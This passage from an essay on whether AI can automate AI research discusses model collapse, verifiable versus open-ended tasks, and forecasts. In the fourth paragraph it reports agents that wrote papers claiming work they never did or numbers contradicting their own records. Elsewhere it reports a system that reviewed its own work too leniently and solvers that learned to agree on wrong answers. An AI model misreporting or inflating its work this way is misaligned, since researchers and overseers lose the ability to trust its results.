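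Zenil and colleagues take the opposite view and infer limits from proofs about collapse. They conclude that a model that learns from its own output can't keep improving if outside information runs out too fast. The replace experiments support this, as do the solvers that learned to agree on wrong answers. But the proofs do not apply to a loop with an independent check, such as the rules of Go in AlphaGo Zero's training. Laboratories have such checks where code has to run, models are exposed to real data and users complain, so the analogy fails there. Zenil and colleagues themselves no longer regard leading systems such as Fable and OpenAI's Astra as purely statistical language models. Their argument applies best where one model writes the data and a closely related model grades it. It would apply more widely if laboratories took people out of the remaining steps.

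Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect AI to keep improving quickly but see a "growing chasm" between its performance on verifiable and open-ended tasks. The contrast between unit tests and self-assessment in the training experiments supports this view, as does a direct test of research ability. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), which Kapoor co-wrote, agents worked on the central questions of two unpublished papers, and the papers' authors graded the results. The agents did all the engineering without help but made little progress on the questions.

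Nature Portfolio's *别想了，AI还不能帮你做研究* (2026) adds that the system ran on Claude Opus 4.8, with six days and $3,000 of computing credit for each paper. The system settled on a hypothesis too early, failed to backtrack when a method didn't work, and reviewed its own work too leniently. The two papers scored 2 and 1 out of 6. Some outside experts thought a stricter program around the model would have fixed part of the problem.

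Other sciences show a similar gap. *Into the Unknown* (Welleck, 2026) describes 135 follow-up papers that nine leading agents wrote on problems from US national laboratories. None of the papers met all the conditions the scientists had set, and 114 failed an integrity check, most often because they reported work the agent had never done or numbers that contradicted its records. Forecasts show a related gap. According to *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026), extrapolations from benchmarks imply that AI can reliably complete tasks 33 times as long as those OpenAI measured in its own work, and 41 times as long as Google's.

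These results describe specific models at one point in time, and the test of open-ended AI research covered only two papers. Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat that test with newer models. They also take the automation of AI research seriously. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) accepts that it could cause a discontinuity that their general view of AI as a normal technology would not cover.

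The training experiments also can't show that open-ended judgement is necessary for faster progress. Anthropic argues that most progress comes from scaling something up, finding what breaks and fixing it, and much of that work is verifiable. It estimates that setting direction makes up a single-digit percentage of the work. If the figure were 5%, automating everything else could make research up to 20 times as fast, given enough computing power, even if AI got no better at choosing questions. Research could then speed up further only if people chose directions faster or AI learned to choose them well.
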